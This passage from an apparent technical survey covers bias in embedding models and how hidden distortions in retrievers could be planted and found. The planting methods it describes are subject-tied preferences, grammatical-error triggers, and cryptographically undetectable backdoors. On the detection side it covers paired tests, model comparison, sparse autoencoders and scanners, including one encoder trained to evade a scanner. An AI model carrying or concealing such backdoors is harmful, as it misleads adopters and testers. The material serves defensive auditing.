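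This may help explain a result in *LEACE*, which erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and used the vectors to predict each person's profession. The paper measured how much the share of correct predictions differed between men and women in the same profession. After the erasure, the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier to the altered vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158, even though a linear classifier could not predict gender from those vectors across the whole collection.

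He and colleagues showed how a check can miss this, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is common among patients with that diagnosis. After LEACE, classifiers could detect a tube with an AUROC of 0.80. Knowing only the diagnosis would give 0.89, so someone comparing the two scores might conclude that the vectors revealed nothing extra. Yet classifiers could still detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.77. The erasure also made the collapsed lung itself harder to detect, lowering a linear classifier's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.73.

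The paper's alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the average embeddings of images with and without tubes within each diagnosis, but leaves the overall correlation between tubes and diagnosis in place. It raised the score for detecting a collapsed lung to 0.87, while tubes remained about as easy to detect within each diagnosis. On the photographs of faces, it helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly correlated. To use it, a developer must know the task in advance and have data labelled for both the task and the attribute. A general-purpose embedder has no single task, so its developer cannot do this for every adopter.

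### Whether a fix survives fine-tuning

Even if the maker of a model reduces a bias, an adopter may bring the bias back by fine-tuning the model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether biases that a language model learns in its original training carry over to the fine-tuned model. They found that reducing bias in the original model may not help after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully is more promising. But the original model still matters, since simply changing how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective in their tests if the model had already been pre-trained.

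*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) reports similar experiments with BERT. One task was to predict occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. Adding random noise to the model's input embeddings barely changed the bias of the final classifier. The share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data explained more of that bias than the original model's associations did.

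Baksi and colleagues then tried to fix the data. Using equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation made no difference, because other words in the biographies still indicated gender. Deleting the 75 most relevant words that were close to "he" or "she" in BERT's vectors reduced the bias in every occupation. The first result, from adding random noise, is weak evidence about whether a targeted fix would survive, because the noise was not aimed at gender.

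*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) provides evidence that reducing bias in a language model can also reduce it after the model is fine-tuned for another task. The researchers trained a model to reduce bias on one or more tasks, replaced its classification layer, and fine-tuned it on a new task without further bias controls. The effect may have lasted because they trained the whole model to behave differently, whereas a projection only edits the model's output.

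All three studies concern classifiers built on language models, and none tested dense retrieval. Adopters who fine-tune an embedding model cannot assume that the maker's bias measurements still apply, a problem that doesn't arise if they use the model's vectors unchanged.

### Methods for current embedders

Current embedders read whole texts, so a developer can also try to reduce bias by changing the input. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* added the sentence "This person's gender is unknown" to its descriptions of people's occupations. A score of 0.5 would have meant that occupations no longer leaned towards either gender. All 19 models scored between 0.69 and 1.0, because either the stereotypes persisted or occupations in general moved towards women. One possible reason for the move towards women is that texts mention gender more often when they are about women, a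 pattern that earlier researchers found on Wikipedia.

In a small retrieval test with one of the models, a neutral query ranked passages about men above those about women. Adding to the query that gender was unknown put the passages about women first. The paper proposes running two searches instead. The first uses a female version of the query and keeps the top k passages. The second uses a male version and keeps every passage down to the lowest-ranked one from the first search. This method found all 15 relevant passages in the example. It needs no retraining, but it doubles the number of searches, can return a longer list, and works only for biases the developer already knows about.

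Another way to reduce bias is to delete names. Manchanda and Shivaswamy began by measuring how much names matter, replacing the names of people and countries in summaries of films and books. The plots stayed the same, so a model unaffected by names would give the versions a cosine similarity of 1. The average similarities for 14 models ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

They then had a language model delete the names before embedding the text. They tested this on ten sets of three paragraphs they had written. In each set, one paragraph had the same meaning as the first but different names, and another had the same names but a different meaning. Before the deletion, 13 of the 14 models had an AUROC below 0.4, so they usually gave the paragraph with the same names a higher similarity score than the one with the same meaning. Afterwards, all 14 had an AUROC of at least 0.94. Ten sets is a very small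 test, and the researchers designed it to expose the problem. On a larger test, which compared similarity scores with people's ratings of 1,600 summaries, rank correlations improved for 13 models, though only slightly for some of the strongest. For Voyage AI's model, the correlation fell from 0.359 to 0.322.

Running every text through a language model adds cost and delay, and a search for a named person no longer works. The anonymised texts could also still reveal gender, because the researchers instructed the language model to keep pronouns such as "he" and "she". Rewriting the input can fail for other reasons. For example, translating patients' questions from African American Language into standard English barely improved the results of three retrievers.

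A third approach is to design the model so that developers can adjust it. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that gives each token several fixed vectors, called senses, and represents a text as a weighted sum of them. To find the senses that respond most to gender, the researchers compared pairs such as "he" and "she". A sense separates the two words by gender if their vectors for that sense point in opposite directions. The researchers then halved the weight of the two most sensitive senses.

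On 1,765 queries without gendered words, this reduced the measured gap between female and male words in the top ten documents from 0.064 to 0.053. On the general ranking test, nDCG@10 fell from 0.402 to 0.395. Developers can change the weight at any time without retraining. But the model has only 170 million parameters, and developers would have to replace their existing model with it. It also only reranks 100 documents that keyword search has already chosen.

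Adopters who build RAG systems can also offset the language model's bias by using an embedder biased in the opposite direction. They then have to decide how strong the embedder's bias should be.

### Someone has to define neutral

All these methods require someone to choose which attribute to remove, and many also need labels or word lists for that attribute. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gendered words and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They acknowledge that choosing these words is partly subjective. "Rabbi", for instance, is usually associated with men, but some Jewish congregations have female rabbis. "Nursing" can mean a profession open to anyone or breastfeeding a baby.

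Removing bias also requires someone to choose a neutral point. Some developers would place "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she", but a researcher who wants vectors to reflect employment statistics would disagree. For politics, even the midpoint is disputed, because it depends on which parties or publications define the two ends.

Third, developers must choose when the attribute should count. Bolukbasi and colleagues could keep the link between "she" and "ovarian cancer" because they could decide word by word which links to remove. Developers can't do this with a sentence embedder, which has no fixed vocabulary to sort. If they remove the gender direction from every text, a search for a women's refuge may return more men's refuges. Editing the model's internals is no easier, because the attention heads that carry gender can also help match a document to a query.

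With simple projection, a developer can at least make this choice for each query. Removing the direction from the query alone has the same effect on the dot product as removing it from both sides:

q' · d = q · d − (q · g)(d · g) = q' · d'

The developer could therefore leave the stored document vectors unchanged, and use the altered query for "how to ask for a pay rise" and the original one for "pregnancy". The developer wouldn't have to rebuild the index, but someone would still have to decide which queries to alter.

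### The case for removing bias anyway

Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that less biased software could contribute a little to changing society, and that software should at least not amplify existing bias. They are answering a possible objection that vectors merely reflect society, so people should try to change society instead. They accept that a gender association can be a useful statistic in some applications, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality because of the risk of discrimination.

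Partial removal can also be enough for a particular use. Gonen and Goldberg recovered the old bias by training a classifier to look for it, but a dense retriever that ranks by dot product has no such classifier. If the retriever ranks some documents higher because they share a gender component with the query, subtracting that component removes that cause of bias, even if a classifier could still infer gender from the rest of the embedding.

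The loss of accuracy is sometimes small. In the experiment with biographies, the gap between men and women was still about a fifth smaller after refitting, and accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. A developer may also be able to estimate the loss in advance. On the photographs of faces, He and colleagues used the original vectors to predict most of the variation in the main part of the loss that LEACE would cause for linear classifiers. For a recruiter whose shortlist depends on tiny differences in score, even a modest reduction in the gap could change who gets an interview, if the gap also shrinks among applicants for the same job.

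## Distortions put in on purpose

Developers can shift an embedding model's bias while barely lowering its retrieval scores, so someone could secretly alter a model and offer it for others to use. Whether adopters would notice depends largely on how many ordinary queries the change affects.

### Three forms

An implanted distortion can take three forms:

- **A constant lean** affects queries on every subject. A news retriever might always rank articles from one political side slightly higher.
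- **A preference tied to one subject** appears only in queries about that subject. A retriever might rank hostile articles first when someone asks about a particular company, and work normally otherwise.
- **Triggered behaviour** appears only when the input has a certain feature, such as an unusual phrase. Without that feature, the results look like those of an unaltered model.

A company's name is also a kind of trigger, but ordinary users type it, so a tester who thinks of that company can find the preference with a few queries. A secret phrase may never appear unless someone who knows it uses it.

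### Why an average can miss them

Suppose a model scores 0.526 on a benchmark of 10,000 queries, and a distortion makes 0.1% of those queries fail completely. The ten failures lower the score to 0.526 × 0.999, or about 0.5255. If each query scores either 0 or 1, the standard error from the choice of test queries alone is about 0.005, ten times the drop.

A preference tied to one subject may lower the benchmark score even less. A hostile article about a company can be relevant to a question about that company, and the benchmark then gives full credit for retrieving it. If no test query contains the trigger, triggered behaviour doesn't change the score.

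A constant bias can also leave the average almost unchanged, but it affects the results of whatever queries a tester uses. The tester only has to measure the right thing, such as the political leaning of the top ten articles.

With an unaltered copy of the model, a tester could run the same 10,000 queries through both versions and see which ten results had changed. But adopters rarely have such a copy. The maker may have built in the distortion from the start, in which case no clean version ever existed.

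### Demonstrations and real cases

In *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) altered an embedder so that it favoured hostile documents about one named company in 97.7% of tests, up from 18.2%. The altered embedder kept a competitive benchmark rank. Such a preference has no effect if a collection contains no hostile documents, because an embedder can only select from the documents in the collection.

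*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that grammatical mistakes in a query can act as a trigger in dense retrievers. The retrievers returned normal results for queries without errors, but often returned passages the researchers had planted when a query contained grammatical mistakes. The planted passages made up only 0.048% of the collection, or about 10,000 of 21 million. In one example, an ungrammatical question about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid in the Harry Potter films returned an advert for a fringed skirt.

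Real users often make grammatical mistakes, so many will set off this trigger without any help from an attacker. A tester who includes some badly written queries and reads the results also has a good chance of noticing the skirt.

Both demonstrations took place in the laboratory, and Suri and colleagues calculated their model's leaderboard rank without submitting the model. No public report appears to document anyone releasing an embedding model with a hidden preference for certain content. The absence of reports is only modest reassurance, because few adopters run tests that would reveal such a preference.

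### Ownership watermarks

Ownership watermarks are related to these distortions but benign. They protect developers from customers who collect enough vectors through a paid interface to train a copy of the model and then sell access to it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, describe several such methods. One of them, EmbMarker, moves the vectors of texts that contain certain secret words close to a secret target vector. A copy trained on the model's output reproduces this pattern, so the owner can test a suspected copy by sending it texts with the secret words and checking how close their vectors are to the target.

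The watermark is technically triggered behaviour, but it doesn't promote any content. The maker can also disclose that the model has a watermark and keep only the trigger words and the target secret.

According to Zhang and colleagues, existing watermarks leave detectable patterns, and a thief can erase the watermarks by rotating, scaling or shifting the vectors. After a rotation, texts with the secret words no longer lie near the target, but the stolen model still works for search because all its vectors have rotated in the same way.

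The detectable patterns suggest that a hidden trigger can leave traces even when its maker tries to avoid them. Rotating the vectors easily defeats a watermark, because the owner checks for it by comparing vectors with a fixed target outside the model. But rotation would not remove a preference for certain documents. That preference lies in the similarities between queries and documents, which rotation preserves, so the rankings would stay the same.

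Zhang and colleagues propose replacing watermarks with fingerprinting, which compares the overall shape of two models' vector spaces and requires no change to the model. If developers used fingerprinting, they would have less reason to put secret triggers in their models, and anyone using a model who found such a trigger would have more reason to be suspicious.

### What the 2022 theorems prove

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a distortion could escape every practical test, rather than only the tests tried in an experiment. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on the bank's test data, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as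 altering the last digits of the amount.

This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered classifier from one the company trained honestly. An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the model grows. Their results depend on what the tester can see.

If one-way functions exist, any classifier can be given a backdoor that a tester who can only query the model cannot detect. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes they exist. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The method is not designed to hide the mechanism from someone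 who reads the weights, but even that person could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

**A tester who sees all the weights and training data.** Here the researchers proved undetectability for two simple kinds of model:

- **Random Fourier features.** These models multiply the input by random numbers, apply a cosine and train only the last layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.
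- **Networks with one hidden layer of random weights.** The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of spotting slightly increased variation along a direction that involves only a few of many coordinates.

Both have a single layer of random numbers that training never touches, whereas current embedders have many trained layers.

### What changed in 2026

Several groups have since studied models closer to the ones people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved that backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers can also be hidden from testers who see the weights, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling altered models from clean ones, where 0 is no better than guessing. The altered models lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy,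 which someone with the original model might notice.

Choudhary and colleagues' proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that training does not naturally produce such a copy. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a tester could tell the altered model from an ordinary one by its noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noise is harmless and that a sound detector should not reject a model because of it. But an adopter can still reject any model with unexplained noise. Eggen and colleagues' own method also works on modern image classifiers, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

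The result closest to embeddings comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their secret lets its holder find, for any input, a very different input with almost the same output. For an embedder, this would mean two unrelated items with nearly the same vector. The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input;
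- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell the altered model from the unaltered one. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million numbers compressed into 100, that limit is 0.01, which means a tester given one of the two models at random would identify it correctly at most about 50.5% of the time.

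This secret could also serve as a watermark. Once the maker reveals it, anyone can run two queries and confirm that the outputs are nearly identical. The check would still work if someone rotated the vectors, because it compares the two outputs with each other rather than with a fixed target.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the key to the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can find changes to the input that work at least as well. The backdoor is still easy to build. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference from clean models. They did not reproduce the argument from lattices, and a few tests cannot rule out that others would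 detect the backdoor.

| Result | What the tester sees | Models covered | What the hiding depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | All weights | Random Fourier features | Hard lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | All weights | One hidden layer of random weights | Hardness of sparse PCA |
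| Choudhary and colleagues | All weights | Pre-trained image classifiers | Hardness of sparse PCA, and a noisy copy for comparison |
| Eggen and colleagues | All weights | Modern image classifiers | A conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Deep networks that meet three conditions | No assumption about hard problems |

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another result in the tester's favour. It covers models that learned their trigger only from the labels on their training examples. A tester who has the weights and as many representative examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger too, because the same training would teach it to the tester's copy of the model. In experiments with four language models, the altered models recognised a secret trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the tester's models did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule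 behind the trigger was too hard for the tester to learn, the attacker could not install it either.

The difficulty is that a tester who has never seen the trigger has no examples to learn from. Kaneko doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems, because the backdoors in those theorems do not enter the model through labels.

Recent work on cryptography could affect the lattice assumption. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack*, reports that Anthropic's model found a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, though current US standards hold. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a faster attack on some lattice-based problems, which ChatGPT derived with Smart's prompting. The result depends on a theorem from other recent preprints, and the paper does not claim that the attack is practical.

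Neither result gives testers a usable way to find a backdoor. If someone found a fast method for solving the underlying lattice problems, the proof for random Fourier features would no longer hold. The query-only theorem would still hold as long as one-way functions exist. Bogdanov and colleagues' altered models would stay hidden, but people without the secret might be able to find the matching inputs.

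### Why the proofs do not cover a lean on ordinary queries

The definition of undetectability limits what a backdoor can do. An altered classifier has to be as accurate on ordinary data as an honestly trained one, so the inputs that trigger the backdoor must almost never occur by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues write that these inputs "must have vanishing density".

A constant bias shows up in the queries a tester would try. If a retriever noticeably shifts the top ten articles to the political right in half of all news searches, a tester can detect this by running a few hundred searches and counting the articles on each side, without the model's weights or a key. Cryptography can hide which rare inputs trigger a backdoor, but it can't hide a change in the results of common queries.

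The theorems also assume that the holder of the key alters an input to change the output, as when an applicant pays to have a loan form adjusted. In a search engine, the person who types the query is usually not the attacker. Even Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, which concerns distances between outputs, requires someone to alter an input precisely. It also requires a fixed random first layer, whereas text embedders normally train theirs.

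A tester may not always be able to recognise a deliberate lean, because models also lean when their makers didn't intend it. If the maker of GTE-base had quietly pushed its gender lean from −0.25 to −0.30, a tester could measure the −0.30 but couldn't show that part of it was deliberate. An adopter who wants balanced results can correct the lean without knowing its origin, but a court deciding whether the maker cheated would need other evidence, such as training records.

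### Reach against concealment

The more ordinary queries a distortion affects, the more people it reaches, but the fewer queries a tester needs to come across it. If it affects one query in ten, a few dozen random queries will almost certainly include an affected one. If it affects one in a million, the tester needs millions of queries, but the distortion changes very few searches.

A secret trigger only partly avoids this trade-off. It lets an attacker choose when the distortion appears, but somebody has to put the trigger into each query. That may be enough to mislead one person, but misleading millions would take another route, such as documents that carry the trigger, since a single document can appear in many people's results. Tests on a benchmark's own documents would miss these planted ones. Once they are in a live collection, however, they appear in ordinary results, where the adopter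 can count them.

A slight bias spread over many users is harder to detect. Suppose an unaltered retriever puts a left-leaning article first in 50% of searches, and an altered one does so in 50.1%. Over 100 million searches, the alteration changes the top article about 100,000 times. A tester needs about 1/d² searches to detect a difference d at twice the standard error, so detecting this one takes about a million. A difference of one percentage point would take only about 10,000.

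A large company or research group could run a million automated searches, and paired tests can work with far fewer, as the one on political questions did. Deciding what counts as neutral is harder. If the labels for left and right are slightly off, or the collection is slightly unbalanced, the error can easily exceed 0.1 percentage points, and more searches will not reduce it. A lean that small could therefore go undetected because people disagree about how to measure it, even though it affects ordinary queries.

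A distortion can also be large and common but involve an attribute that nobody thinks to test. For example, a purchasing tool's embedder might favour suppliers from one region. This bias could change the results of a fifth of all searches, and the embedder could still pass every audit for gender, race and politics. Sorting the results by region would reveal the bias.

Testing many attributes at once is statistically feasible. With 1,000 attributes and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would raise a false alarm by chance. A stricter threshold can prevent most false alarms, and detecting a lean of the same size then takes only about four times as many queries. Labeling the data is harder, since someone has to think of "region" and then find out where each supplier is based.

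Because of this trade-off, a far-reaching distortion is hard to make undetectable, but it can go undetected for years if testers don't measure the attribute it affects. Relying on this oversight is risky for its maker if the weights are public, because anyone who later thinks of the right attribute can test the same model.

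## What a developer can test before adopting a model

Which checks a developer can run on an embedding model depends on whether they have access only to its interface, also to its weights, or to its training data as well.

| Access | Main checks | What they can find | What they miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Paired tests, comparison with other models, analysis of the vectors | Biases on ordinary queries | Secret triggers, and subjects nobody tests | Writing test pairs and labelling documents |
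| Weights | Comparison with the original's weights, backdoor scanners | Fixed words that take over the whole vector | Preferences with no such trigger | Seconds to about an hour of computing per model, plus expertise |
| Training data | Counts and searches | Skewed or planted training pairs | Changes made outside the published data | Storage and reading time, or retraining to confirm that the data is genuine |

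Developers can run most of the checks that could reveal a value-laden bias using only the vectors. These checks include association scores such as WEAT, but those scores depend heavily on the word lists and often fail to predict what an application does, so search results are a better place to start.

### A paired test on the adopter's own documents

Imagine a company that wants an embedder for a purchasing tool and worries that the model may favour suppliers from the north of the country over those from the south. It could test this as follows:

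1. **Set the standard first.** Write down the attribute, the norm and the smallest gap that would matter. Here the norm might be that two suppliers with the same offer should be equally likely to reach the top ten.
2. **Collect real material.** Take queries that buyers have typed and, for each one, a relevant document from the company's own collection.
3. **Make the pairs.** Write a northern and a southern version of each document, changing only the place names.
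4. **Search with one version at a time.** If both versions are in the collection together, they compete with each other for places.
5. **Score each pair.** Give it 1 if only the northern version reaches the top ten, −1 if only the southern one does, and 0 otherwise. The average is the gap.
6. **Repeat the test on the finished application.** A reranker or filter may shrink the gap or widen it.

The company also needs a control, such as a second northern version that names a different northern town. Without one, it could mistake general brittleness for a regional bias. Seshadri and colleagues found such brittleness in CV rankings, which were sensitive to names.

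A sign-flip test shows whether chance could explain the gap. If region made no difference, each pair would be as likely to score 1 as −1. The tester flips the signs of the scores at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* did this 50,000 times. Because several of its question pairs came from the same article and were not independent, it calculated its margins of error by resampling whole articles.

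If the attribute is in the query, the tester writes pairs of queries instead. The researchers in that study took two useful precautions with their political questions. They excluded the article each pair came from, because it contained the answer, and they checked that the two questions in a pair were close in subject. The average cosine similarity within a pair was between 0.72 and 0.85, depending on the retriever, compared with 0.57 to 0.77 for questions about the same article from different angles.

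Query pairs can't detect a lean that is the same for every query. If a retriever always ranks right-leaning articles higher, both queries in a pair retrieve more of them, and subtracting one result from the other cancels the effect. To find this kind of lean, a tester needs document pairs, or neutral queries on a balanced collection.

### How many pairs and subjects to test

The number of pairs needed is roughly

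n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the smallest gap worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the pair scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ.

Suppose that in 6% of pairs only the northern version reaches the top ten, and in 3% only the southern version does. The gap is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.30, so the company needs 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009 = 784 pairs.

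An assumed standard deviation of 0.30 is realistic for political questions too. The margins of error in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* imply standard deviations of about 0.23 to 0.30. The researchers could use only 1,416 to 2,663 of their 3,723 pairs, depending on the retriever, because both questions in a pair had to retrieve another article on the same story. At those rates, a tester would have to write between 1,100 and 2,100 pairs to get 784 usable ones.

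Testing a brittle model takes more pairs. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, name changes pushed CVs out of the top five 46% of the time. If switching versions changed the outcome in the same share of pairs, detecting a gap of 0.03 would take about 4,000 pairs.

The company needs still more pairs if it fears a preference tied to a single subject, such as one supplier, but doesn't know which one. A Bonferroni correction keeps false alarms rare by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% for each of 1,000 suppliers. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 4.06, and the test for each supplier needs about 2,400 pairs.

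That makes 2.4 million pairs in total, or 4.8 million queries if the company uses query pairs. At 30 tokens per query and an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, embedding them would cost about $14. Writing the pairs is harder. A language model can do it, as GPT-5-mini did for the political questions, but someone should check a sample.

Even a test this large covers few subjects. If the company's documents mention 100,000 suppliers and the distortion concerns one of them, a random sample of 1,000 suppliers has a 1% chance of including it. If that supplier is included, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.03, so the overall chance of finding the distortion is 0.8%. Testing more pairs for each supplier can't raise that chance above 1%.

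A better plan is for the company to test every supplier roughly, then thoroughly test those that stand out and those its buyers search for most. Detecting a gap of 0.30, ten times as large, takes only about 35 pairs per supplier, even after correcting for 100,000 tests. That is 3.5 million pairs in total, not many more than the thorough test of 1,000 suppliers needed. *TokenScanner (2026)* is similarly exhaustive, scanning the model's full vocabulary for triggers in add-ons for image generators.

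### Comparison with independent models

A developer can also look for distortions without first choosing an attribute to test. This involves running the same queries through the candidate model and several embedding models from other makers, then finding the queries where the candidate ranks results differently from the others.

Suppose the candidate ranks a hostile article about a supplier third, while four other models rank it 14th, 17th, 21st and 26th. The candidate ranks it 16 places above their median of 19. A single difference means little, because models without hidden values often disagree. The adopter should average the differences over many hostile articles about that supplier, then do the same for other suppliers. If most suppliers average between −2 and 2 places and this supplier averages 12, the adopter should run a paired test for it.

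Comparing a model's rankings with those of other models can expose an implanted distortion, because the other models' makers are unlikely to have added the same one. But if all the models learned the same bias from similar text, their rankings shift together and the comparison doesn't reveal it. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, for example, the political gaps of the five dense retrievers differed by at most 0.022, so comparing the models would not have revealed their shared bias.

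An unusual ranking doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. Models that nobody has tampered with can favour different groups, as Mistral's and Cohere's embedders did in the CV tests. A newer model may also rank an article differently because it was trained on more recent text.

The comparison works best if the models have different base models and training data, since models from one family may share an implanted distortion. Keyword search is useful to add because it has no trained weights to alter, although its results will differ from every embedder's on many queries. Most of the extra work is encoding the documents again with each model, so the adopter may want to use a sample. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often this method detects an implanted distortion in an embedder.

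### Analysing the vectors

Once a paired test has found a bias, the vectors can show which queries it affects. If d₁ and d₂ are the vectors of a document's northern and southern versions, the difference in their scores for a query q is

q · d₁ − q · d₂ = q · (d₁ − d₂)

The company can average d₁ − d₂ over all its document pairs and take the dot product of that average with each query vector in its logs. Suppose the average is (0.010, −0.020). For the query (0.6, 0.8), the score gap is 0.006 − 0.016 = −0.010, so the southern versions score 0.010 higher on average. For (0.8, 0.6), the gap is only −0.004. The company can rank its queries by this gap, which takes little computing, to decide which ones to examine first.

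This method and linear probes both require the tester to choose which attribute to look for. A probe trained to recognise politics or dialect would not reveal a preference for suppliers from one region.

A sparse autoencoder can break vectors down without labels. It is a small neural network that describes each vector using a few features from a very large set:

z = TopK(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the original vector and z lists the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, and ĥ is the vector rebuilt from the features that remain. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make ĥ as close as possible to h.

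In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that SimLM, a dense retriever, produced for about 8.8 million passages and 500,000 queries. The autoencoders had 32 times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, but only about 32 to 128 features were active for each text. A language model then described each feature by summarising the passages that activated it most. For a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s, the active features included "Economic inflation definition and causes".

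People who saw only descriptions of a passage's active features picked the right passage out of ten 94.3% of the time. When they also saw descriptions of a query's features, they correctly predicted which of two passages the retriever had ranked higher 90% to 94% of the time.

But the rebuilt vectors kept only 80% to 90% of the original score on one standard retrieval test, and lost 11% to 19% of the variation among the vectors. Keeping more active features reduced the loss but made each feature harder to interpret. An autoencoder could discard a bias and still rebuild the vector well, because a bias can be a very small part of a vector. For example, a component with a cosine of 0.08, the average for occupations on the gender direction in Google News, makes up only 0.6% of a vector's squared length.

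Park and colleagues wanted to explain the retriever's rankings, and did not report looking for social or political bias. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* describes a similar method for matching a retriever's features to concepts that people recognise. No published study of a retriever, including these two, appears to have uncovered an unknown bias with this technique.

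A developer could still use it to follow up an unusual ranking. If the candidate model ranks certain articles much higher than other models do, the features those articles share with the query may suggest why. Reading every feature would take more work, since a model with vectors of 1,000 numbers would have 32,000 features at the same ratio.

### Comparing a fine-tuned copy with its original

A developer who downloads a fine-tuned model can often also download the base model, which is a better reference than an unrelated model. The developer can run the same queries and documents through both and list the subjects whose rankings changed most.

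In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested this idea on language models that write text. They fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10, 30 or 50 that added biased content to one kind of task. One copy mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its answers to requests for verse, and no secret phrase was needed to trigger this.

One method compares the next-token probabilities of a fine-tuned model and the original across 141 kinds of task, and shortlists the three where the models differ most. For each of these, it collects 90 answers from each model. It flags the fine-tuned model if some wording appears in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the original's.

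The method identified the right task for 56 of the 108 models. It did better when the biased content appeared in at least 60% of a model's answers on that task, identifying the task for 45 of 53 models. It flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Searching all 141 tasks without a shortlist flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also introduces repeated phrases.

When the researchers removed the affected task from the list of tasks, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples from more tasks also hid the bias. Among 12 altered models, the method identified the right task for 8 when those examples covered 20 tasks, but for at most 2 when they covered 40 or 100. Expanding the shortlist from three tasks to ten brought the number back to 8.

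For an embedder, the developer could compare rankings instead of next-token probabilities, and subjects instead of tasks. This version appears untested, and ordinary fine-tuning would pose the same difficulty. Fine-tuning a model on legal documents will change its results for thousands of legal queries, and a planted preference for one law firm would be easy to overlook among them.

Developers who have both models' weights can also subtract the original's from the copy's. If every difference is zero, the copy is unaltered. Otherwise the differences show which layers changed, but not which documents the change favours. Sun and colleagues tried using the models' internal values to find the affected task and did no better than they did with the outputs alone.

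### Scanners that search for triggers

Backdoor scanners try to recover a trigger without knowing it in advance. In a typical backdoored encoder, the trigger outweighs the rest of the input, so unrelated inputs that contain it get nearly the same vector. Several scanners rely on this effect.

DECREE, an early scanner for backdoors in pre-trained encoders, works on images. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) showed that, in one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to random pictures raised the average cosine similarity of their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect on any picture, and flags the encoder if that pattern is very small compared with a whole picture.

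In tests on 444 encoders, 111 of them clean, DECREE's accuracy was close to 100% overall and 87.5% in the worst case. Each scan took 15 to 20 seconds. But DECREE couldn't handle text triggers and could miss triggers spread across the whole picture. It also missed an encoder the researchers had trained to evade it, though that encoder's backdoor worked only 70% of the time, down from 99.9%.

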